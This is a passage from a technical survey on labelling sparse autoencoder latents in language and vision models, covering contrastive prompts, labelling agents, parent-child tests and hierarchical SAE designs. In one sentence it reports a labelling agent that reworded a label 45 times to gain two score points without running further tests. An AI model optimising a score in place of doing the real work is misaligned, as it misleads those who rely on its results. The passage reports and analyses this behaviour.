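Researchers have tested contrastive prompts in more detail on vision models. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. To avoid such errors, they paired each strongly activating image with the most similar image that activated the unit less than average. They then gave both sets to a vision-language model and asked it which concepts appear only in the first.

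For 200 SAE latents from the image model CLIP, with three candidate labels per latent, ordinary prompts produced 390 different labels out of 600 and contrastive prompts produced 529. The contrastive labels also tracked the latents' activations better than the ordinary ones for all but one of the explainer models tested, with a gain of over 18% in the best case.

The rise in the share of different labels from 65% to 88% overstates the improvement. Repeats among one latent's own three candidates also lower that share, so it doesn't measure how often different latents get the same label. Labels can also differ without separating latents, as the coffee labels showed. On a more direct measure, the embeddings of the contrastive labels were only 1.0% more similar to the latent's own images and 0.6% less similar to the contrast images.

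In a second experiment, Bouanani and colleagues chose the best label for each unit from a fixed vocabulary, then added model-written labels to the vocabulary. They scored a label by generating images from it and measuring how strongly the unit responded. Labels from ordinary prompts raised the score by 8.01% on average, and labels from contrastive prompts raised it by 10.26%, so most of the gain did not depend on contrastive prompts.

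Their own method for choosing a label also uses the contrast images. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the embedding of an activating image and $\mathbf{n}$ the embedding of its contrast image, both of length 1, the method computes

$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{p}-\gamma\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}$$

and looks for a label close to the average of these vectors, with stronger activations counting for more. At $\gamma=1$, the formula removes everything that $\mathbf{p}$ has in common with $\mathbf{n}$. This can remove too much. For a latent that responds to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat, and subtracting them left so little of "animal" that the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

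The problem grows as the two sets become more alike. On images of skin lesions, the average cosine similarity between the activating and contrast sets was 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$, while half-strength subtraction leaves one of length 0.56. Half-strength subtraction also scored higher on a measure of correlation with the latents' activations, at 25.3 against 21.6. Contrast still helped here. For one latent, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The contrast images were close-ups too, and Bouanani and colleagues' method chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

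In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared labels written with no silent images, with random ones, with similar real images retrieved in two different ways, and with *counterfactuals*, synthetic pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, and the scores below measure how well it could then use them to detect the concept in new images. A score of 50 corresponds to guessing.

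| Silent images in the prompt | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 58.6 and 59.7 | 64.1 and 63.4 | 61.7 and 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Similar real images did worse than no silent images on all three datasets. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the concept are rare, so the nearest ones differ in other ways that mislead the explainer. When a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL, labelled the faces, similar images did better than no silent images, but random ones again did better than similar ones. Counterfactuals helped most with faces, where a generator can remove a hat or glasses. They worked badly for global concepts such as "open water", because it is unclear what the same image would look like without the water.

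These results don't directly contradict those of Bouanani and colleagues, who used different models and scores and mainly compared using similar silent images with using none. But they weaken the assumption that the closest negatives are always best. A prompt should probably mix random and close silent texts. The scores in the table also measure how well a label detects a concept, so a label that makes a finer distinction gains little if few test images require that distinction.

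Counterfactuals are easier to make in text. Changing "Dr. Patel" to "Doctor Patel" removes a period and changes little else, and one run of the model shows how each latent responds. The limit that Meissen and colleagues found probably applies here too, because some features, such as the legal style of a contract, can't be removed with a single edit.

### Agents that test their own drafts

A labelling agent is a language model that can run such experiments itself. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the Fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, built one after manually checking Delphi's labels for 50 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described input patterns when the latent's effect on the next token explained it better, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

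Their agent can test a draft label by writing four kinds of text: texts that should make the latent fire, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and texts designed to prove the label wrong. For one latent that seemed to concern video, it wrote sentences about music videos. The latent didn't fire, and the agent concluded that the latent responds to recorded evidence.

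Despite cases like this, the agent's labels scored no better than Delphi's. Across 27 latents, the average of three scores was 81.6% for the agent, 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts, who could test their own prompts and amplify latents to see the effect. The experts' labels were often more precise, which lowered their scores. For example, one expert described a latent as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label had a detection score of 59%, compared with 97.5% for Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'". Parkhamchuk and Payne think that qualifications confuse the judge. The scoring also gave the agent an incentive to reword labels. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points, without doing any further tests.

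*SAGE* (2025) reports a more positive result. Its agent writes several explanations for a latent, designs experiments to separate them, and revises them after seeing how the latent responds. The paper claims significantly higher accuracy than existing methods, both in predicting activations and in generating texts that activate the latent. The second test may account for some of the difference, because labels score better on it when they name the precise trigger. He et al. show two labels that fail this test. Neuronpedia describes one latent in terms of web development instructions, but texts written from this label didn't activate the latent at all. Texts written from SAEExplainer's label, which names the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, activated it strongly. Neuronpedia's label for another latent, third-person singular verbs, was also too broad, since the latent responds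 to the word "Hates" in film titles.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts that make a latent fire but don't fit its label. Such texts show that the label is wrong or too narrow. They also had the model paraphrase texts that made the latent fire so that it no longer did. If such a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a label that describes only the meaning is too broad.

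Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, or about $6,000 to $27,000 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents. At the rates EleutherAI estimated for its pipeline, isolated labels for the same dictionary would cost about $14 with Llama 3.1 or $90 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It makes sense to reserve agents for groups of latents that a cheaper method has failed to separate.

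### Labelling a group together

The following procedure combines parts of these methods. Nobody has measured how well the combination works, and the results for the punctuation latents are invented.

The first step is to sample 40 excerpts for each of the five latents, spread over its range of activations, with half for writing labels and half for checking them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the two sets more strictly by taking them from different articles. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, which reduces the risk that the judge accepts a vague phrase because it would have used the same one. In the first round, the explainer labels each latent alone and produces "punctuation marks", "periods", "periods", "question marks" and "commas".

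Next, the explainer gets the 20 writing excerpts for all five latents in a single prompt. Each excerpt has one marked token and a list of which of the five latents fire on that token. The lists come from the recorded activations, so they need no extra model runs. They show that P2 fires on the period in "Dr." while P1 doesn't. They also show the exception in P0's label, since P0 is missing from the list for every question mark.

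One prompt for the whole group uses far fewer tokens than separate prompts for every pair. With excerpts of 32 tokens, the five latents need about 3,200 tokens in one prompt and 12,800 across all the pairs. For a group of eleven, such as the San Francisco latents, the totals are about 7,000 and 70,000.

The explainer then revises the labels. Each label must begin with what the latent fires on, and should add a difference only if the draft label would also fit an excerpt on which the latent doesn't fire. The explainer may also answer that two latents don't differ, because otherwise the prompt practically forces it to invent a difference. The revised labels are "periods that end a sentence" for P1, "periods in abbreviations and numbers" for P2, and "punctuation marks, but not question marks" for P0. The labels for P3 and P4 don't change.

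To check the labels against each other, a judge sees the excerpts that the explainer didn't use, with one token marked in each. For every label, it predicts whether the latent fires on that token. Assuming the judge applies each label exactly as written, its predictions would be:

| Marked token | Latents that fire | Predicted from the drafts | Predicted from the revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
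| Period at the end of a sentence | P0, P1 | P0, P1, P2 | P0, P1 |
| Period in "Dr." | P0, P2 | P0, P1, P2 | P0, P2 |
| Question mark | P3 | P0, P3 | P3 |
| Comma | P0, P4 | P0, P4 | P0, P4 |
| Colon | P0 | P0 | P0 |

The draft labels lead to three wrong predictions out of 25, and the revised labels lead to none. A simpler test, asking the judge to pick the one latent that fires, wouldn't work for this group because P0 fires together with three of the others.

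The excerpts may not cover every boundary between the labels, so the last step is to write texts that do. Both revised period labels fit the final period of "She works at Acme Inc.", which belongs to an abbreviation and also ends a sentence. The explainer can pair this with "Acme Inc. hired her", run the model on several such pairs and record which latents fire. Suppose that P1 fires on the final period of the first sentence and P2 doesn't. The finished labels are then:

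| Latent | Label | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | "Punctuation marks, including periods and commas, but not question marks" | P3 |
| P1 | "Periods that end a sentence, including after an abbreviation" | P2 |
| P2 | "Periods in abbreviations and numbers, except at the end of a sentence" | P1 |
| P3 | "Question marks" | P0 |
| P4 | "Commas" | P0 |

Whenever a label changes, the judge has to check it against the rest of the group again, because a broadened label may now overlap with a neighbour's.

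This procedure works only for differences that show up in the input. Two latents may fire on the same texts but push the model towards different next words, as with the plural-noun latents in McCann's audit that predict "are" or "were". For such pairs, the prompt should also list the words each latent promotes most. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that about 15% of the latents they examined were mainly about the output, and that the automated methods described all of them by their inputs.

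### How contrastive labels go wrong

An explainer given only a few excerpts can easily find a difference that isn't there. Suppose a property such as the past tense holds for half of all texts and is unrelated to either latent. With five excerpts per latent, there is a 7% chance that the property holds in at least four of one latent's excerpts and at most one of the other's, so about seven of every 100 such properties will look like real differences. With 20 excerpts per latent, the chance of an equally lopsided split (at least 16 against at most 4) falls to about 0.007%.

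An invented difference will usually fail to distinguish the latents on excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen. If a second attempt with fresh excerpts produces a different distinction, that also suggests the first was invented. The excerpts should come from the whole activation range. Parkhamchuk and Payne point out that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A difference between the strongest examples of two latents may therefore disappear at weaker activations.

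Overemphasising the contrast can also produce a purely negative label, such as "not periods in abbreviations" for P1. This looks informative next to P2's label, but it also fits commas, question marks and the word "coffee". The elephant that became a tree is a similar mistake, because the contrast removed what the latent and its neighbours have in common. A detection test that includes random texts on which P1 doesn't fire exposes the problem quickly, because a judge given only this label would expect P1 to fire on almost everything. A labeller can avoid the problem by deleting the contrastive clause from each finished label and checking that the rest still describes what the latent fires on.

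Contrastive labels can also go out of date while the latent stays the same. "Unlike P2" doesn't help a reader if the next release of the dictionary has no P2, or uses that number for something else. Even if all the old latents survive, a new one that fires on the periods in initials, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien", could make P2's label ambiguous. If each latent has five neighbours and retraining replaces 10% of the dictionary at random, about $1-0.9^5=41\%$ of the surviving latents will lose at least one neighbour. The label should describe the difference in words, as in the table, with latent numbers kept in a separate field. The maintainer can then compare new neighbour lists with that field and recheck only the affected labels.

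Some pairs of latents are duplicates and should share a label, with a note such as "no difference from P9 found in 40 excerpts". Usually, the judge can't tell such a pair apart with any of the proposed labels, and each new sample of excerpts suggests a different distinction. The note should include the number of excerpts because a small test can miss a small difference. With 40 excerpts, a judge who is guessing between two latents will be right about half the time, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a difference that raised its accuracy to 60% could easily go unnoticed. The note also lets a collision audit list these duplicates separately from labels that nobody has compared.

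## Describing parent and child latents

A contrastive label suits P1 and P2 because neither kind of period includes the other. For P0 and P4, we use a parent-child description instead, because every comma is a punctuation mark and so the comma latent fires on a subset of the tokens that activate the general punctuation latent. To write one, we first have to identify the parent, and the obvious test accepts some unrelated pairs and rejects some real parent-child pairs.

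### Testing whether one latent is the parent of another

The obvious test is containment, also known as *activation coverage*, which is the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires:

$$\mathrm{cov}(p,c)=\frac{|A_p\cap A_c|}{|A_c|}$$

Here $A_p$ and $A_c$ are the sets of tokens on which the candidate parent and the candidate child fire. In the earlier coffee example, latent A fires on 1,000 tokens and the espresso latent D fires on 100 of them, so A's coverage of D is 1.0, while their Jaccard overlap is only 0.10. Two latents that fire on 550 tokens each and share 100 also have an overlap of 0.10, but each covers only 18% of the other, so neither is a parent. Coverage is also worth computing in the opposite direction, because two latents that each cover close to 100% of the other are duplicates. In the coffee example, D covers only 10% of A.

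Absorption breaks the test, because the parent goes silent on tokens where its meaning still applies:

| Parent's behaviour on the child's 100 tokens | Parent's tokens | Shared tokens | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on all of them | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Silent on 60 | 940 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Silent on all of them | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The child's meaning falls under the parent's in all three rows, but the last two would fail any sensible cut-off for coverage. P0 and P3 are an example of the last row, because P0 never fires on question marks.

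Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that coverage also accepts unrelated pairs. One cause is latents that fire very often. In one of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, latent 3098 fires on 20% of tokens and has no evident meaning. It perfectly covered most of the interpretable latents they checked, so a coverage test would make it the parent of much of the dictionary. One possible correction is to divide coverage by the share of tokens on which the parent fires. A parent that fires on 20% of tokens can then score at most 5, while one that fires on 1% can score up to 100.

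Another cause is weak activation. Latent 1343 in a different dictionary responds to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Coverage gives it three children. Two respond to more specific times, one of them to Monday, but the third, latent 15275, fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent also fires weakly on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. Ignoring activations below, say, 10% of the parent's maximum would probably remove this child, at the risk of losing some real ones.

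Cao and colleagues propose a second test, the *reconstruction condition*, which compares directions instead of tokens:

$$S(p,c)=\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\;\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ estimates the direction of the concept the child responds to. It consists of the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. All vectors have length 1. The score is high only if both decoder directions point partly towards the child's concept, as they should if the parent supplies the general meaning and the child adds the specific one.

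The earlier example of the word "short" shows how this differs from the other measures. There, $\mathbf{s}$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{h}$ is the direction for the word itself. The full concept has direction $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt{2}$. The parent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{s}$ in the first two rows below and an unrelated direction in the third.

| Pair | Child's direction | Coverage | Decoder cosine of parent and child | Reconstruction score |
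|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent fires, child adds the rest | $\mathbf{h}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Child has absorbed the parent | $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated latent that always fires too | $\mathbf{h}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this idealised case, only the reconstruction score gives the right answer in every row. Decoder cosine between parent and child works only after absorption, because otherwise the child's decoder direction need not include the parent's. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that pairs with a coverage of exactly 1 had an average absolute cosine of 0.044 in one of their own dictionaries and 0.060 in a standard one. Some of those pairs are spurious, which lowers the average, but a search for parents by decoder cosine alone would probably miss many real parents.

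With real latents, the classifier's weights are only an estimate. A classifier that separates "short" from other words starting with "S" may rely mostly on $\mathbf{h}$, which would lower the parent's score. The reconstruction condition can also point to the wrong parent. For the Monday latent, the time latent's direction was only the third closest to the classifier's weights. A latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", was second. The coverage test rules that latent out, so Cao and colleagues require a pair to pass both tests.

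Requiring both still rejects every fully absorbed child, since its coverage is zero. A narrower dictionary can help identify the parent. Latent N, from the narrow dictionary in the first section, fires on all punctuation marks, so its coverage of P3 is 1. If matching latents across dictionary widths shows that P0 is N's main successor, P0 is probably P3's parent even though the two never fire together.

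The alternative is to look for the gaps directly. Chanin and colleagues could do this because they knew which tokens start with "S". Latent 6510 detected these tokens with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines misses and false alarms). No SAE latent in their study did as well as a linear classifier trained for the purpose. Every token that the classifier accepts and the latent misses is a possible exception. The child is the latent that contributes most along the classifier's direction on that token, measured as the latent's activation multiplied by its cosine with that direction. The cosine alone would be misleading, because it was only 0.12 for the latent that had absorbed "short". For properties less clear-cut than first letters, a judge could supply the list of cases by applying the parent's draft label to a sample of texts.

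### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

These tests search for a hierarchy in a dictionary trained without one. Some designs build it in. The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann and colleagues, puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation vector without help, so do the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

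$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i\le m}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested sizes, and the last term helps revive latents that have stopped firing. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. General latents tend to come first because a small dictionary has to cover everything with few latents.

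The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{s}$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If the later latent has absorbed the general one, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionary's reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption raises the reconstruction loss by at least 1. It lowers the activation penalty described in the first section by only $0.59\lambda$, which is less than 1 unless $\lambda$ exceeds 1.7. A penalty that strong would suppress most of the activation of any single feature of length 1.

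The argument holds only if a size boundary separates the two latents. If both are among the first 2,048, every nested dictionary that contains one also contains the other, and the loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them.

On the first-letter task, with 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard SAE that used the same rule for choosing active latents. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the standard SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent for female names that still fired on both. Since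 first letters are an unusually neat hierarchy, the tenfold reduction in absorption may not carry over to vaguer hierarchies.

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't specify which early latent is the parent of a later one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make this explicit by giving each latent of an ordinary SAE a small SAE of its own. They started from earlier findings that a language model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis among dogs. Their reconstruction has the same form:

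$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j\in K}\Big(z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{\Pi}_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\mathbf{\Pi}_j^{\text{down}}\mathbf{x}\big)\Big)$$

$K$ is the set of active top-level latents, 32 per token, and $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$. The matrix $\mathbf{\Pi}_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces the activation vector to four or eight dimensions, where latent $j$'s own SAE picks at most one of its 16 or 64 sub-latents, and $\mathbf{\Pi}_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. A sub-latent can therefore fire only if its parent does. The main part of the loss is

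$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+0.1\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the top-level latents alone. The second term is there so that these latents mean something by themselves and don't just switch the small SAEs on.

When trained on activations from Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed them better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents and showed less absorption. Muchane and colleagues also checked whether translations of a sentence activate the same latents. They listed the eight strongest latents on the last token in each language and counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two lists. For English and French, this count averaged 8.4 with the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 with the ordinary one, so the lists shared an average of 3.8 and 3.1 latents respectively. Even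 with the hierarchical SAE, over half of each list differed on average.

The Tree SAE extends the idea to several levels. Each latent is assigned one parent from an earlier level, or none, and can fire only when that parent does:

$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_p^*(\mathbf{x})>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss, with one reconstruction per level that uses that level and all the levels above it. Because the best parent isn't known in advance, training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error.

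Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small, mostly with dictionaries of 24,576 latents. They sampled 100 parents per dictionary and counted a child as genuine if its direction and its parent's were both among the five closest to the classifier's weights. Tree SAEs had substantially more genuine pairs than the other designs, and about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs. The measure somewhat favours Tree SAEs, since their gating and loss aim at the same two conditions. Even so, some of their pairs fail the reconstruction condition, and they have more latents that never fire than the other designs.

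### What nesting guarantees about meaning

The design of a Tree SAE forces a child's coverage by its parent to always be 1, so high coverage is not evidence that the two latents have related meanings. The time latent with a child for "Republican" and "Democrat" comes from a Tree SAE.

The multi-level loss gives some protection. Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified case with one parent and one child, and argue that training should either align both directions with the child's concept or let the parent represent that concept by itself, leaving the child with nothing to add. A standard SAE's loss would also permit a parent unrelated to the concept. The analysis relies on several approximations, and the "Republican" child shows that the protection is incomplete in practice.

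Even when a parent and child share a subject, the child may not be a *kind* of the parent. In the hierarchical SAE, a latent for marriage has sub-latents for marriage, engagement and divorce, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. Another latent has "Bay Area" as the parent and "Stanford" as a child, which are related by location. A latent for airports has children for US airports, the size of airports and the token "airport". Sub-latents can also activate strongly on unrelated text. One of the strongest contexts for the engagement sub-latent is a proposed tie-up involving Oracle, and one of the strongest for the marriage sub-latent is a highway near a place called Bridal Falls.

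| Dictionary | Fixed by the design | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Early latents reconstruct the input without the later ones | Which early latent, if any, is a later one's parent |
| Hierarchical SAE | Each sub-latent has one parent, fires only with it, and excludes its siblings | Whether the child is a kind, a part or an associate of the parent |
| Tree SAE | Each latent has at most one parent and fires only with it | Whether the two share a meaning at all |

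A labeller therefore has to check and name the relation even in these dictionaries. The architecture saves the work of searching for candidates.

### Writing the two labels

None of the studies discussed here compared parent-child labels with isolated ones, so the following procedure is based on the properties of the tests and architectures above. The results for the punctuation latents are again invented.

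The parent's label has to cover everything the parent fires on, and a random sample of excerpts may miss some of it. Suppose commas make up 60% of P0's tokens, sentence-ending periods 30%, periods in abbreviations and numbers 5%, and colons, semicolons and exclamation marks the remaining 5%. A random sample of 40 excerpts has a 13% chance of including none from the last group, and the explainer might then label P0 "periods and commas". A better sample has ten excerpts from the tokens where each child fires and ten from the tokens where no child fires. The excerpts where no child fires are the most informative, because they show what the parent covers beyond its children.

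The explainer also needs to see the absorbed cases, which are texts that fit the parent's draft label but on which the parent is silent. For P0 these are the question marks. In SAEs that keep only the strongest activations, a parent can also be silent because stronger latents displaced it, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call *rank interference* in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Before writing an exception, the labeller should therefore check that the parent is silent on question marks in many different contexts, or at least record the share of cases in which it is silent.

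The child's label consists of the category the parent represents and what distinguishes the child within it. To write it, the explainer compares texts where both latents fire with texts where only the parent does. The second group contains the hard negatives for the child, and the recorded activations already include it. For an absorbed child, no token activates both latents, so the explainer has to compare the parent's texts with the child's.

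| Latent | Parent | Coverage by P0 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | – | "Punctuation marks of all kinds, except question marks" |
| P1 | P0 | 1.0 | "Punctuation: periods that end a sentence, including after an abbreviation" |
| P2 | P0 | 1.0 | "Punctuation: periods in abbreviations and numbers, except at the end of a sentence" |
| P3 | P0, found through N | 0 | "Punctuation: question marks, on which the general punctuation latent is silent" |
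| P4 | P0 | 1.0 | "Punctuation: commas" |

P0 fires on periods and commas even though they have latents of their own, so its label doesn't exclude them, and a label such as "other punctuation marks" would be wrong. The table also shows two kinds of child. P4 fires together with P0, which supplies the general meaning. P3 fires without P0 and has to supply both the general and the specific meaning, so switching off P3 probably removes more information than switching off P4.

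Starting every child's label with "Punctuation" adds little in this small group, since readers already know that a comma is punctuation. Including the parent's general meaning is more useful when it isn't clear from the child's own excerpts. For example, all the excerpts for latent 1085 contain the word "short", so an isolated label would be "the word 'short'". The parent-child label would be "the word 'short', and also the fact that it starts with S". Reading more of the latent's own excerpts would not suggest the part about S.

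If the parent and child are related by location or association, the label should show this, as in "Stanford, as part of the Bay Area" or "divorce, within the subject of marriage". Asking the explainer to choose between "kind of", "part of", "associated with" and "unrelated" makes it less likely to default to "kind of" when that is false.

When absorption is partial, as in the example with 60 silent tokens out of 100, "often silent on" is accurate wording for the parent's label. Both writing "except" and leaving out the exception would be wrong. The 60% belongs in a separate field because it depends on the corpus. If the parent fires on the child's tokens only in certain contexts, the explainer should look for what those contexts share.

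Finally, a judge can apply the parent's label to the child's texts. The judge should accept them for P1, P2 and P4 and reject them for P3, which the label excludes. If the judge rejects them where coverage is high, either the parent's label is too narrow or the pair is spurious. The label "words about time" wouldn't fit texts about Republicans and Democrats, so this check would catch the false child of latent 1343 without the need to train a classifier.

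### The case against trees

All of this assumes that a latent has one parent. When Bussmann and colleagues drew their trees, some latents had several parents in the narrower dictionary that passed the similarity cut-off. They kept only the most similar parent to make the diagrams readable, and they warn that the trees do not comprehensively represent a model's structure.

Results from meta-SAEs suggest that latents commonly have multiple parents, which a tree can't represent because it gives each latent only one. A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it breaks each latent into a few components that other latents share. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 *meta-latents* on a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, and an average of four meta-latents were active per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into components that include scientists,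 famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for rugby split into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with "R".

To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's components and asked which of five latent labels they matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, so the model only had to recognise the general subject. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The decompositions are rough, but good enough to show that many latents combine several more general meanings. Some components are hard to read as parents, such as Californian cities, which was a component of the latent for the Android operating system along with mobile phones and operating systems.

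Training can reduce this sharing, though perhaps not by much. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and its meta-SAE together and penalised the main SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE could reconstruct easily:

$$p_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i-\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of latent $i$'s direction, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 large, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%, and the average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

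The 7.5% reduction depends on the baseline, a single ordinary SAE whose average correlation was 0.00227. Four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained averaged 0.00215, and against those the reduction is only about 2%. In one example, an ordinary latent fired on the word "too" in all its senses, and joint training produced one latent for "too" as in "too hot" and another for "too" as in "me too". The original latent's label had a fuzzing score of 0.73, and the two new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. For "let", the original label scored 0.64, and the three new ones scored 0.65, 0.27 and 0.50. The new latents may well be more precise, but their labels were not easier to verify. These latents could naturally be described as siblings, with labels such as "the word 'too', meaning 'also'".

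A further objection concerns what happens when a concept becomes more specific. If latents behaved like a list of properties, a yellow shovel would activate everything that a shovel does, plus something for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, putting up to five adjectives in front of each one in the sentence "This is a …". They compared the latents active on the noun itself, $F(t_0)$ with no adjective and $F(t_k)$ with $k$ of them, and computed the share that had been lost:

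$$\mathcal{R}^{(k)}=\frac{|F(t_0)\setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

If 50 latents fire on "shovel" and 20 of them don't fire on the "shovel" in "yellow shovel", the rate of lost latents is 0.4. The rate would be 0 if the latents worked like a list of properties, with "yellow" added to the list. Bolik and colleagues found that the active latents changed substantially more than human judgements of the concept would suggest. In artificial data with known features, however, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to keeping the old latents and adding new ones.

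This is a problem for any test of parenthood based on firing, because a general latent may not stay active in more specific cases. But the lost latents may not be the ones for shovels. The adjective changes the noun's position and the word before it, and a latent that responds to either could switch off without any change in the concept. The researchers also point out that the result is meaningless for SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, since each newly active latent must replace another.

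Bolik and colleagues also compared latents with human categories, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between a category's latents and those of its members was essentially uncorrelated with these ratings. Clustering words by their shared latents recovered human categories no better than clustering them by the model's raw activation vectors. A hierarchy built from shared firing may therefore describe the dictionary fairly well and still poorly reflect how people categorize birds.

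Zhang and colleagues propose a *concept lattice*, in which a latent can have more than one parent. The lattice pairs each set of latents with the inputs on which all of them fire, and orders the sets by inclusion. The period in "Dr." could then belong under both P2 and a latent for titles such as "Dr." and "Mrs." Zhang and colleagues stress that the lattice's order, which is that of the firing sets, need not match the order of human meanings. P3 would still not fall under P0, because P0 doesn't fire on question marks.

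The record for each latent could list every parent that passes the tests, with its coverage and the type of relation, and leave the field empty if none does. The label needs to mention only the parents that help a reader. For Einstein, "Albert Einstein, the German-born physicist" covers two parents. A latent for a comma needs no more than one. If a general latent has split completely, the resulting sibling latents have no parent in the dictionary to name.

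## Grouping latents into families and summarising them

Sibling latents can share a family summary even when the dictionary contains no parent latent for them. Before writing the summary, a labeller has to choose a rule for grouping latents into families, and different rules produce families with different meanings.

### What the members of a group have in common

Most grouping methods build a graph with a point for each latent and a link between any two latents that are similar enough. They differ in how they measure similarity and in how they cut the graph into groups.

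One way to group latents is to link those that fire together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) records which of an SAE's 384 latents fire on each of 106,360 driving scenes. It excludes 125 latents that fire on fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one that fires on more than half, then links any two of the other 258 whose firing is sufficiently correlated. Two latents belong to the same group, or *connected component*, if a chain of links joins them.

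A single stray link can merge two unrelated groups into one component. *Community detection* reduces this risk by looking for sets of latents with many more links among themselves than to the rest of the graph. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses SAEs to study training data, linked the 1% of latent pairs whose firing was most informative about each other and applied the Leiden algorithm, a standard community detection method. It then dropped groups of fewer than four latents, leaving 814.

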